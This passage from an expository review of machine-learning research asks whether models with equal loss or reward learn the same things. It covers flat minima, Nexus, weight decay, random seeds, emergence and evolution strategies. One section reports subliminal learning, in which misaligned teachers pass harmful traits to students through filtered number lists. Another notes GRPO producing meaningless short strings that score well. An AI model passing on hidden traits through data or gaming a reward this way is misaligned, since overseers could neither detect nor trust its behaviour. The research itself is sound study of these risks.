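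| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A (%) | Accuracy on task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The look-up table has the lowest loss and the worst accuracy on both tasks. The ordinary transformer must therefore have learned something about sentence structure in a form that a linear classifier can use and that the probabilities alone do not provide.

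This result is consistent with the theorem of Roeder and colleagues that models with identical predictions have linearly related representations in their last layer. The two transformers' losses are 0.008 and 0.010 above the lowest possible loss, so their predictions need not be identical. Nielsen and colleagues proved that models can have close predictions without having similar representations.

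Of the three methods, longer training is the fairest challenge to the loss-only version of the claim, because it changes only the training procedure. However, its effect was among the smaller ones, and the result supports Betker's condition that a model needs enough training time. Adversarial training proves that a bad solution with low loss exists, but nobody would use it to build a useful model. Using a larger model changes the architecture, not the training procedure.

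### Why noise leads to flat minima

To explain why extra training helps after the loss has stopped falling, Liu and colleagues measured how flat the minimum was. A minimum is flat if the loss rises only slowly as the weights move away from it. They used the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvature along each weight. A smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

They proved that SGD drifts towards flatter minima even when the loss is already as low as possible. The example of "tea" and "coffee" shows why. Suppose the model gives "tea" the correct probability of 0.8, computed from a score z as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient with respect to z is −0.2 whenever the next word is "tea" and 0.8 whenever it is "coffee". These average to zero, but no single example has a gradient of zero, so the weights keep moving. The variance of the gradient is

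0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

The curvature of the loss is also 0.8 × 0.2. The noise variance and the curvature are equal at the minimum for any model that predicts the true probabilities, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

Now suppose that the model computes z as the product of two weights, u and v. Every pair with uv = 1.386 gives the right probability. The trace at such a pair is 0.16(u² + v²), which is smallest when u and v are equal. If the gradient with respect to z is g and the learning rate is η, one step of SGD changes u by −ηgv and v by −ηgu. Some algebra then shows that

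new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (u² − v²)

So every step brings the weights closer to balance, whichever word comes next. With a learning rate of 0.1, the imbalance shrinks by about 0.16% per step, or about 80% in 1,000 steps. Gradient descent on the whole dataset would stop at any pair with uv = 1.386, because the average gradient there is zero.

The general theorem assumes that the solutions with the lowest loss form a smooth, connected surface and that the learning rate η is very small. SGD then moves along this surface in the direction that reduces the trace fastest. The number of steps this takes grows as 1/η², and larger batches slow the movement further by reducing the gradient noise. Earlier theorems of this kind required artificial label noise, because gradient noise disappears once a network fits every example perfectly. With text, the noise remains, because even a perfect model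 can't be certain of the next word.

In the example with u and v, all the solutions make the same predictions, so flatness alone doesn't make a model more useful. Liu and colleagues proved a separate result for a model that must restore one missing bracket in a string of matched brackets. The model can either count left and right brackets, which takes two neurons, or rely on many random features. Both methods reach zero loss, but the random features partly cancel each other, which makes the minimum steeper, so counting is the flattest solution. It also transfers to the later task of counting the mismatch in arbitrary strings of brackets.

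Their experiments fit this explanation. On another grammar task, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 50.2% and raised the trace from 8.0 to 19.3. The trace also fell as training continued after the loss had converged. But this is a correlation, and the experiments used AdamW, while the theorem is about SGD. Liu and colleagues say that reaching the lowest possible loss on real text currently takes too much compute, so ordinary pretraining may stop before this drift has much effect.

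### Nexus and common minima

The best evidence against the loss-only version in a language model of realistic size comes from Nexus, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their comparison of Muon and AdamW. Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code, and each source has its own loss. The weights that minimise the average of these losses may be far from the best weights for any single source, or they may be close to the best weights for every source, which Chen and colleagues call a common minimum. Both kinds of solution can have the same average loss.

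They expect common minima to work better on new tasks. In their simplest model, the loss on each source is a bowl of curvature a and depth c, and the lowest points of the bowls scatter with variance σ². Training on K sources puts the weights at the average of K lowest points. The expected losses are

training sources: c + (a/2) σ² (1 − 1/K)

a new source: c + (a/2) σ² (1 + 1/K)

The loss on the new source is higher by aσ²/K because the weights were fitted to the K training sources. So if two solutions have the same training loss, the one with less scatter does better on new sources. The argument assumes that new tasks resemble the training sources, and it predicts only a small advantage when K is large. Chen and colleagues say that pretraining typically uses more than 50 sources.

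Nexus uses the effect of order described in the previous section. It makes a temporary copy of the model and takes a small step on one batch, then on the next, and so on. The total movement of the copy replaces the gradient, and AdamW uses it to update the real model. After a step on batch A, the gradient on batch B includes the extra term −ηH_B∇L_A. Averaged over both orders of the two batches, the movement follows the direction

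∇L_A + ∇L_B − (η/2) ∇(∇L_A · ∇L_B)

The last term rewards weights at which the two gradients point the same way, so that learning from one batch also helps with the other. Nexus rescales each step to a fixed size so that it rewards agreement in direction rather than large gradients. It adds almost no computation.

Chen and colleagues compared AdamW with and without Nexus in three settings, using models with 3 billion weights. In the main setting, the learning rate stayed constant for most of training and then fell. Each table cell gives the result for plain AdamW first, then for Nexus. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

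| Setting | Pretraining loss | Average benchmark loss | Average accuracy (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1.606, 1.602 | 1.633, 1.601 | 37.1, 40.3 | 44, 59 | 32, 40 |
| Twice as many tokens | 1.591, 1.588 | 1.623, 1.593 | 38.0, 41.7 | 54, 62 | 33, 33 |
| Cosine schedule | 1.526, 1.528 | 1.572, 1.541 | 41.0, 43.4 | 60, 59 | 32, 41 |

The pretraining losses are not exactly equal, but the difference is too small to explain Nexus's lower benchmark loss. Doubling the number of tokens lowered AdamW's pretraining loss by 0.015 and its benchmark loss by 0.010. At that rate, Nexus's 0.004 lower pretraining loss in the main setting would account for a drop of about 0.003 in benchmark loss, but the actual drop was 0.032. With the cosine schedule, Nexus had a slightly higher pretraining loss than plain AdamW but still had a lower benchmark loss.

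The gains on individual benchmarks are much less stable than the average. The 15-point gain on GSM8K disappeared with the cosine schedule, and the gain on MATH with more tokens. Only two of the eight benchmarks improved in all three settings: MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the hardest subset of GPQA, a set of science questions. MMLU improved by only 1.1 to 4.5 points, and the scores on the GPQA subset were close to chance. *Navigating LLM Valley* also warns that differences in prompt format and ordinary benchmark noise can make optimisers with similar loss look different. So the average benchmark loss is good evidence against the loss-only version, but the scores are only weak evidence against the weakest version, which is about capabilities.

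The strength of the effect also depended on the size of Nexus's temporary steps. As Chen and colleagues increased it from 0.01 to 0.10, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 40.2%, although pretraining loss also rose slightly, from 1.598 to 1.602. At 0.40, the loss reached 1.622 and accuracy fell to 37.7%.

The evidence that common minima cause the gains is weaker. Chen and colleagues trained the finished models further on each benchmark to find the nearest minimum for that task. This minimum was usually closer with Nexus than with plain AdamW, but never by more than 3%. On GSM8K, the benchmark with the largest gain, the benchmark's gradients agreed less with those of the pretraining text under Nexus than under AdamW.

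Nexus may work partly by changing how much the model learns from each source. When the share of mathematics in the training text rose from 10% to 70%, Nexus's advantage on mathematics shrank and its advantage on general knowledge grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that Nexus acts like an automatic adjustment of the data mixture towards rare or hard-to-learn sources. If so, models trained with and without Nexus have the same average loss but not the same loss on every source. A defender of the loss-only version could then ask for a comparison between models that match on every source.

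### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

The comparisons of Nexus all tested models straight after pretraining. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested models after fine-tuning. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with AdamW at different weight decays, then fine-tuned each model on twelve tasks. The table gives the weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss and the one with the best average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

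| Model | Training tokens per weight | Lowest pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the setting with the lowest pretraining loss was not the best after fine-tuning. The clearest example is the OLMo-2 models that trained for longest. Weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave pretraining losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, but after fine-tuning, the models with weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better than the one with 0.1.

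In three of the five groups, Han and colleagues also found models with similar pretraining losses that performed differently after fine-tuning. These cases suggest that the training procedure matters beyond its effect on the loss, even if a very low loss itself makes a model harder to fine-tune.

High weight decay also leaves smaller weights, so the same fine-tuning steps change them proportionally more. Han and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning settings explained the result by varying the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of fine-tuning for one group of models. The models pretrained with high weight decay still did better.

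Han and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Linear classifiers could read the sentiment and topic of a text more accurately from the activity of models with high weight decay. These models also had a smaller gap between their performance on training text and on new text. In some attention matrices, a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the number of directions in use. These findings are all correlations, from groups of at most ten models each. They also caution that in very large models, or models trained for much longer, the benefit of a lower pretraining loss may outweigh the benefit of high weight decay for fine-tuning.

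### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the different ranges of settings the studies tried. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared weight decays of 0.033 and 0.1. Han and colleagues found that varying weight decay below 0.1 had little effect even on the pretraining loss, and that the fine-tuning advantage appeared at 0.3 to 1.0. Nexus and layer stacking are also further from ordinary practice than anything in the 6,000 checkpoints.

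Model size may matter too. The average gain from Nexus grew steadily from 0.8 points in a model with 130 million weights to 3.2 points in the largest. An effect of 1 or 2 points would be hard to see in the scattered scores of the small models that Mayilvahanan, Lourie and their colleagues trained.

Hidden differences between models are easier to detect near the lowest possible loss, because the loss has almost no room to vary there. Liu and colleagues had to use artificial text for this reason. But the results for Nexus and weight decay come from ordinary text and models that are probably well above the minimum, so such differences aren't limited to models near it.

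Lourie and colleagues tried weight decays of up to 1, a range that includes the values that did best after fine-tuning in Han and colleagues' experiments, and still found that models with equal loss had a similar spread of scores. But they tested their models without fine-tuning, and two models that give similar answers can still respond differently to further training, as the two-weight example showed. Qu and colleagues found a related effect in real models, where switching from Adam in pretraining to Muon in fine-tuning made the results worse.

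Chen and colleagues matched the pretraining losses of models trained with Muon and AdamW but didn't compare the models after fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned models trained with the two optimisers but didn't match their pretraining losses. Until someone does both, the overlapping curves support the loss-only version for these optimisers only for average performance straight after pretraining.

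## Repeated training runs with different random seeds

The experiments with Nexus and weight decay changed the training procedure on purpose, whereas repeating a run with a new random seed changes it by chance. The loss function, dataset, architecture, optimiser and schedule stay the same, and only the initial weights and the order of the examples vary. Any difference between the finished models must come from one or both of these, or from rounding errors in the hardware.

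Repeated runs also measure how much difference ordinary randomness makes, a baseline missing from Mutlu's study of reversed task histories. Agreement between runs with different seeds proves less than disagreement, though, because deliberate changes to the training could still affect what the network learns.

### How an average can mislead

Suppose five of ten runs score 100% on a task and the other five score 0%. The average is 50%, although no model scores 50%. If a change to the data lets eight runs succeed, the average rises to 80%, which could be mistaken for a small improvement in every model. One has to plot every run to see the two groups, and one needs dozens of runs to estimate their sizes.

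Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found such a split in small transformers that learned to turn English statements into questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", "does" moves to the front. A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

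When six-layer networks were trained with 80 different seeds, most got all such test sentences right, and some got all of them wrong. Both groups did almost perfectly on questions like those in training. The training data also contained statements that the network only had to repeat, and 90% of these had a nested structure that favours the main-clause rule. Changing that share changed how many networks learned each rule, but some still learned the wrong rule at 100%.

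This is evidence against even the weakest version of Betker's claim, the one about capabilities. Forming questions from nested sentences is a clearly specified task, and the seed determined whether a network could do it. A defender of the claim can reply, as with the unseen pairings in the routing experiment, that the data did not determine which rule was right.

Researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that several solutions are consistent with the training data and the usual test score but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described it under that name in 2020. Zhao and colleagues cite the 2020 paper among earlier studies that found differences in performance on stress tests, which use unusual or difficult inputs. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen had reported that copies of the language model BERT with similar test scores varied widely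 in how they generalised.

### Fifty runs of one recipe

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released the largest public set of repeated language-model runs. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds each. The 45 new runs and the original models give ten seeds per size. Each run processed about 300 billion tokens of the Pile in 143,000 steps. The seed also affected how the software packed documents into training sequences, so the models were trained on the same documents but not exactly the same sequences.

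Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was nearly the same across seeds, but the individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ between the original run and the others settled at about 0.5 after 10,000 steps. If each question has four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models give different answers to 37.5% of the questions, although their scores are almost equal. Some of these differences may be near ties, in which a slight shift in probability changes the chosen answer, and κ doesn't distinguish those from firm disagreements.

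The course of training was also consistent across seeds. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could identify parts of speech, topics and other features of the text about equally well for every seed, and this information appeared at the same stages of training. The models therefore encoded similar information, but they may have arranged it differently. Like Elgaar and Amiri, van der Wal and colleagues divided training into five phases using statistics of the weights. In the models with 160 million weights, the last transition came at about step 100,000, with a standard deviation of only 1,600 steps between seeds.

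Two of the ten largest models were outliers. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Both entered the third phase too early, skipped the fourth, and later returned to the first. Long before their benchmark scores dropped, the singular values of their weight matrices became unusually spread out. The spread then shrank sharply as the scores fell.

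Predicting a run's final accuracy from its phases required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so it was not practical as an early warning. The prediction was also made easier by two failed runs, which accounted for most of the variation among the ten. These failed runs show that an unchanged recipe can produce a clearly worse model by chance. Their loss was also abnormal, so they are not evidence against the loss-only version of the claim.

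### Diverging while improving

Benchmark answers are a coarse measure of similarity. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that PolyPythias models gave to the next token. For each pair of seeds and each context, they computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, then averaged it over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They used five of the ten seeds and found four phases:

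| Steps | Difference between seeds | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Steady | Give all tokens similar probabilities |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Learn how common each token is, mostly ignoring context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Begin to use context, each in its own way |
| 2,000 to the end | Falls slowly in larger models | Refine their use of context |

The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the models moved closer to the data while moving further from each other. In the earlier example of "tea" and "coffee", two models that start by giving "tea" a probability of 0.5 could move to 0.9 and 0.665. Their losses would fall by the same amount, but the KL divergence between them would rise from 0 to 0.15.

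By the end of training, models trained with different seeds agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more than they had before training. These differences barely affect the average loss. The same general pattern appeared in grammar tests and in repeated runs of BERT. The early phases overlap with the learning-rate warm-up, so the schedule may partly determine their timing.

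### Skills that only some runs learn

In the same paper as the question experiment, Zhao and colleagues argue that chance explains many sudden gains in ability as models grow. Researchers call a skill emergent if small models lack it and it appears abruptly above a certain size. They usually train only one model per size, so an apparent jump could come from comparing an unlucky run at one size with a lucky run at a larger size.

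To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers of different sizes to count and to add, using 250 seeds per size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, the network is given two numbers and must count from the first to the second. The networks were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. For addition, they were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. To make longer sums learnable, the researchers had the networks write the digits of the answer in reverse order and gave them markers showing which digits belonged together.

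At many sizes, some networks handled the longer inputs well, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. As size increased, performance for a single seed could therefore jump suddenly or rise steadily, depending on the seed. But the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually.

Critics of emergence have argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, in which one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also recorded the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, which changes smoothly as the network improves. The two groups were still visible on this measure.

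Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights scored close to zero, because they didn't answer in the required multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring 25% (the score expected from guessing) or more. Above a 20% share, every copy scored about 25% or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the correct answers (p < 0.001), but the distribution of overall training loss across copies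 had a single smooth peak.

The two groups were thus not visible in the overall loss. But Zhao and colleagues compared whole distributions rather than pairs of models with the same loss, so the successful copies may have had slightly lower losses. The groups also differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format, which is a modest skill. And because most of each copy's weights came from the same pretrained model, the experiment is weak evidence of how much full pretraining runs would vary.

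### Attention patterns and the timing of skills

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the mechanism in all ten seeds of each of the five Pythia sizes. In one test, the prompt contains a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, which the model must supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. Those that did learned it at very different points in training, and the probability of the right answer jumped between consecutive saved checkpoints.

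The jump coincided with a change in attention. Each attention head gives every earlier position in the text a weight, which determines how much information it takes from there. Copying requires at least two heads. One attends to the previous token, so that each position stores a record of the token before it. The other uses these records to find where the current token appeared earlier and copies the token that followed. Both heads spread their attention almost evenly before the jump, and afterwards each concentrated on the positions needed for its part in copying.

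To test whether attention was the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, leaving all other weights unchanged. This restored most of the missing performance, so the earlier model already had most of what it needed except the right attention. They chose the heads that helped most on the same prompt, which probably makes the effect look somewhat stronger than it would on new prompts.

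An artificial task suggests why the timing is random. The input is 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits is the parity of three input bits. The network has to learn which three matter for each output, and as with the parities discussed earlier, a partly correct choice gives almost no useful signal. The loss stays flat for long periods and drops each time the attention heads find the right positions for another output. The order and timing of these discoveries vary with the seed. When the experimenters nudged attention towards the correct positions, the long delays disappeared. They suggest that each head searches separately, so a model with more heads is likely to find a useful pattern sooner.

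Not every such change is so unpredictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, which carry out the copying step just described. They found that the number of training steps before these heads form is about

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. For Pythia's settings this gives about 390 steps, whatever the size of the model. The formation point varied little across three seeds.

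The two findings may be compatible because they measure different things. Aoyama and colleagues measured the attention of a model's best induction head on random repeated sequences. Baherwani and colleagues measured when the correct token became the most likely answer to one particular prompt, which requires several heads to work together. They found that this timing also varied between prompts of the same kind. The basic mechanism could therefore appear at a predictable time even if its successful use on a given prompt depends on chance.

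### Isolating the initial weights

A new seed normally changes both the initial weights and the data order. Subliminal learning helps to separate these two effects. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained more than numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers generated without the owl instruction had no such effect.

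Teachers also passed on harmful traits in this way. A GPT-4.1 teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code wrote lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained students on the filtered lists. These students gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers.

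The trait usually did not transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

A theorem in the paper explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that teacher and student both start at weights θ. The teacher takes a small step εΔ, where Δ points in the direction that most quickly lowers some loss L, such as one that rewards naming owls. Take the simplest case, a model with one output f(x) and half the squared error as the student's loss. On an unrelated input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about ε(∇f(x)·Δ). If the student takes one gradient step to imitate the teacher, it moves in the direction

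ε E[(∇f(x)·Δ) ∇f(x)]

where E is the average over the unrelated inputs. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's is

ε E[(∇f(x)·Δ)²]

A square is never negative, so the student can't move against the teacher's direction. If the overlap isn't zero and ε is small enough, imitation also lowers L, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. The full theorem covers models with many outputs and the cross-entropy loss.

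If the teacher and student start from different weights, their outputs already differ before the teacher learns the trait. That difference mostly determines the student's training step, so the step is nearly the same as it would be if the teacher had never learned the trait. The theorem covers a single step on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the language-model experiments used many steps on filtered text. It therefore explains the effect in those experiments but doesn't guarantee it.

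Cloud and colleagues trained a small network, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits, and gave it 50 extra outputs that played no part in this training. A second network, the student, then learned to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student could afterwards recognise digits with high accuracy, but only if it had started with the teacher's initial weights. A student with different initial weights recovered part of the ability if it first learned to imitate the untrained teacher, so similar starting behaviour can partly substitute for identical initial weights.

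### What survives 300 billion tokens

The later paper *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require the teacher and student to share a starting point. It used Pythia models with 160 million weights. Some of these models share their initial weights but not their data order, and others share their data order but not their initial weights. The researchers trained students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. The gain is the increase in a student's probability of naming that animal, relative to control students whose teachers had no favourite.

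| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

These models have the same architecture and were pretrained on the same text, but they can respond very differently to the same fine-tuning data. The second and fourth rows suggest that the initial weights still affect this response after 300 billion tokens of pretraining. The first two rows show that data order matters too, since changing it alone cut the median gain from 35.3 points to 6.0.

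Initial weights may not be important in every case. In a set of OLMo models, 37% of students beat every control when they had the same initial weights as the teacher but had learned from different text, compared with 48% when they had learned from the same text but started from different weights.

Transfer between unrelated models is also possible but weak. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a million number lists from a Qwen teacher led a Llama student to name the cat in a few per cent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for Qwen students. One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the student learns to add a fixed direction to its internal activity, and the parts of that direction that affect unrelated text work less reliably in other models.

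Researchers also dispute how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that preceded each conversation. In one case, a student named the wolf 97.9% of the time with the instructions used in its training and 13.0% of the time without them. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model with SGD, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

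The effect extends beyond preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that training on unrelated data from a teacher skilled at counting letters raised a student's accuracy at that task from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%.

### Do larger models depend less on the seed?

On several measures, larger models vary less between seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues found that late in training, the predictions of different seeds converged again faster in larger models, even though their five seeds included one of the two outlier runs at the largest size. In the smallest models, the predictions ended about as far apart as they had begun. In the copying test, all ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million weights, and larger models learned the skill earlier on average. Qwen2.5 showed a similar trend. With 10% MMLU questions, the model with 1.5 billion weights scored around or above the guessing level in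 all its runs, while the smaller model's runs split into two groups. But the larger model went through the data five times and the smaller one twice, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

On other measures, making networks larger didn't help or made matters worse. In the question-forming task, nearly all the three-layer networks scored around 70% on the nested sentences because they applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks applied one rule consistently, but the seed determined which one, so they differed more from each other. In the counting task, widening the network first reduced the share of successful runs and then raised it again, although the successful runs kept improving. Among the Pythia models, the largest had the least regular training phases, even after van der Wal and colleagues excluded the two outliers.

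A larger model seems to help most when the data favour one answer and small models often fail to find it. When two rules both fit the data, a larger model may just follow one of them more strictly. The models in these experiments are far smaller than today's leading ones, for which dozens of repeated runs would be extremely expensive. Madaan and colleagues did ten of the largest repeated runs that these studies mention, training a 7-billion-weight Llama model on 210 billion tokens each time. Zhao and colleagues cite that work as evidence that performance on unfamiliar inputs can still vary substantially from run to run at larger scales.

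## Different post-training methods aimed at the same task

Pretraining runs with different seeds start from different weights, so post-training allows a tighter comparison. In post-training, developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions or solve problems. Experimenters can train the same pretrained model with completely different algorithms, using the same questions and scoring rule. The score, called the reward, takes the place of the loss, so they can test whether two models that earn the same reward also behave alike on other inputs.

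### Two ways to raise a reward

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement-learning method for language models. The model writes several answers to a question and a program scores each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If only one of four answers is correct, for example, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. GRPO then follows the gradient that makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

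Evolution strategies need no gradient. They add random noise to every weight to make a few dozen slightly different copies of the model, score each copy, and move the original towards the copies that did well:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

Here N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise in copy i before scaling, Zᵢ is that copy's reward standardised as in GRPO, and α sets the step size.

Take a model with two weights, of which only the first affects the reward. One copy has noise (1, 2) and scores 0.6, and another has noise (−1, 1) and scores 0.4. Their standardised rewards are 1 and −1, so the weights move by

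(α/2) × [(1, 2) − (−1, 1)] = α × (1, 0.5)

The first weight moves in the useful direction, but the second moves only because of random noise. In a model with billions of weights, most of the movement could come from noise, and researchers widely assumed that the method would not work at that scale.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that evolution strategies can train large language models with only 30 copies of the model per step. Earlier studies had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. All methods had the same limit on the number of answers scored. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the seven models they trained,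 with two software implementations of GRPO.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, first implementation | GRPO, second implementation | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies performed best on all seven models. But on the smallest one, switching between two implementations of GRPO changed the result far more than switching between GRPO and evolution strategies. The second implementation ran at its library's default settings, so more tuning might have narrowed its gap with evolution strategies on the larger models.

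The results on mathematics are harder to interpret. A 7-billion-weight model trained with evolution strategies scored about as well as three published reinforcement-learning models, but one of those had learned from a different dataset. Qiu and colleagues also had no separate validation set and chose their checkpoints by their scores on the benchmarks themselves. On two kinds of puzzle, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract patterns in coloured grids, and from under 3% to more than 65% on 4 × 4 Sudokus, but Qiu and colleagues had no reinforcement-learning runs of their own to compare with.

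The most relevant experiment rewarded a model only for short answers. GRPO without a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols, which are short and therefore score well. Evolution strategies earned similar rewards but never produced such strings, even without a penalty. Two models with similar rewards could therefore differ in whether their answers made sense. Among settings that avoided the problem, GRPO reached an average reward of 0.911 with a KL divergence of 1.59 from the original model, and evolution strategies reached 0.919 with a divergence of 0.81. However, the training set had only two questions, so it left almost all of the model's behaviour unconstrained.

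### Similar accuracy, different weights

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, made a closer comparison of the two methods. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each task had 200 training questions. When they trained a separate model for each task, the accuracies in per cent were:

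| Training method | Countdown | Mathematics | Chemistry | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.5 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 83.7 |
| GRPO | 74.5 | 68.8 | 74.9 | 86.6 |
| Evolution strategies, 100 steps | 75.1 | 72.4 | 68.1 | 87.2 |
| Evolution strategies, 300 steps | 78.6 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 88.1 |

The large advantage that Qiu and colleagues found on Countdown has mostly disappeared. Hoy and colleagues then trained one model on all four tasks in sequence. They used 100 steps per task for evolution strategies because 300 steps badly damaged what the model had learned on earlier tasks.

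Evolution strategies moved the weights much farther than GRPO did. After the first task, the weights were a distance of 87.3 from their starting values with evolution strategies and 1.0 with GRPO. After the fourth, the distances were 173.0 and 1.8. The two changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001 (1 would mean the same direction). GRPO left about 88% of the weights practically unchanged, compared with 2% to 4% for evolution strategies.

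Evolution strategies also had more effect than GRPO on tasks outside the current training set. In the median of three seeds, training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by a KL divergence of 0.31 under evolution strategies and 0.01 under GRPO. Averaged over the whole sequence, drift on other tasks was 53% as large as drift on the trained task for evolution strategies and 23% as large for GRPO, though the figure for evolution strategies varied widely between seeds.

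Some of this drift hurt performance. Accuracy on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, scores rose 2.2 points under evolution strategies and fell 1.3 under GRPO. The clearest forgetting appeared in a single-seed repeat with a Llama model, where Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% over the three later tasks under evolution strategies but rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO.

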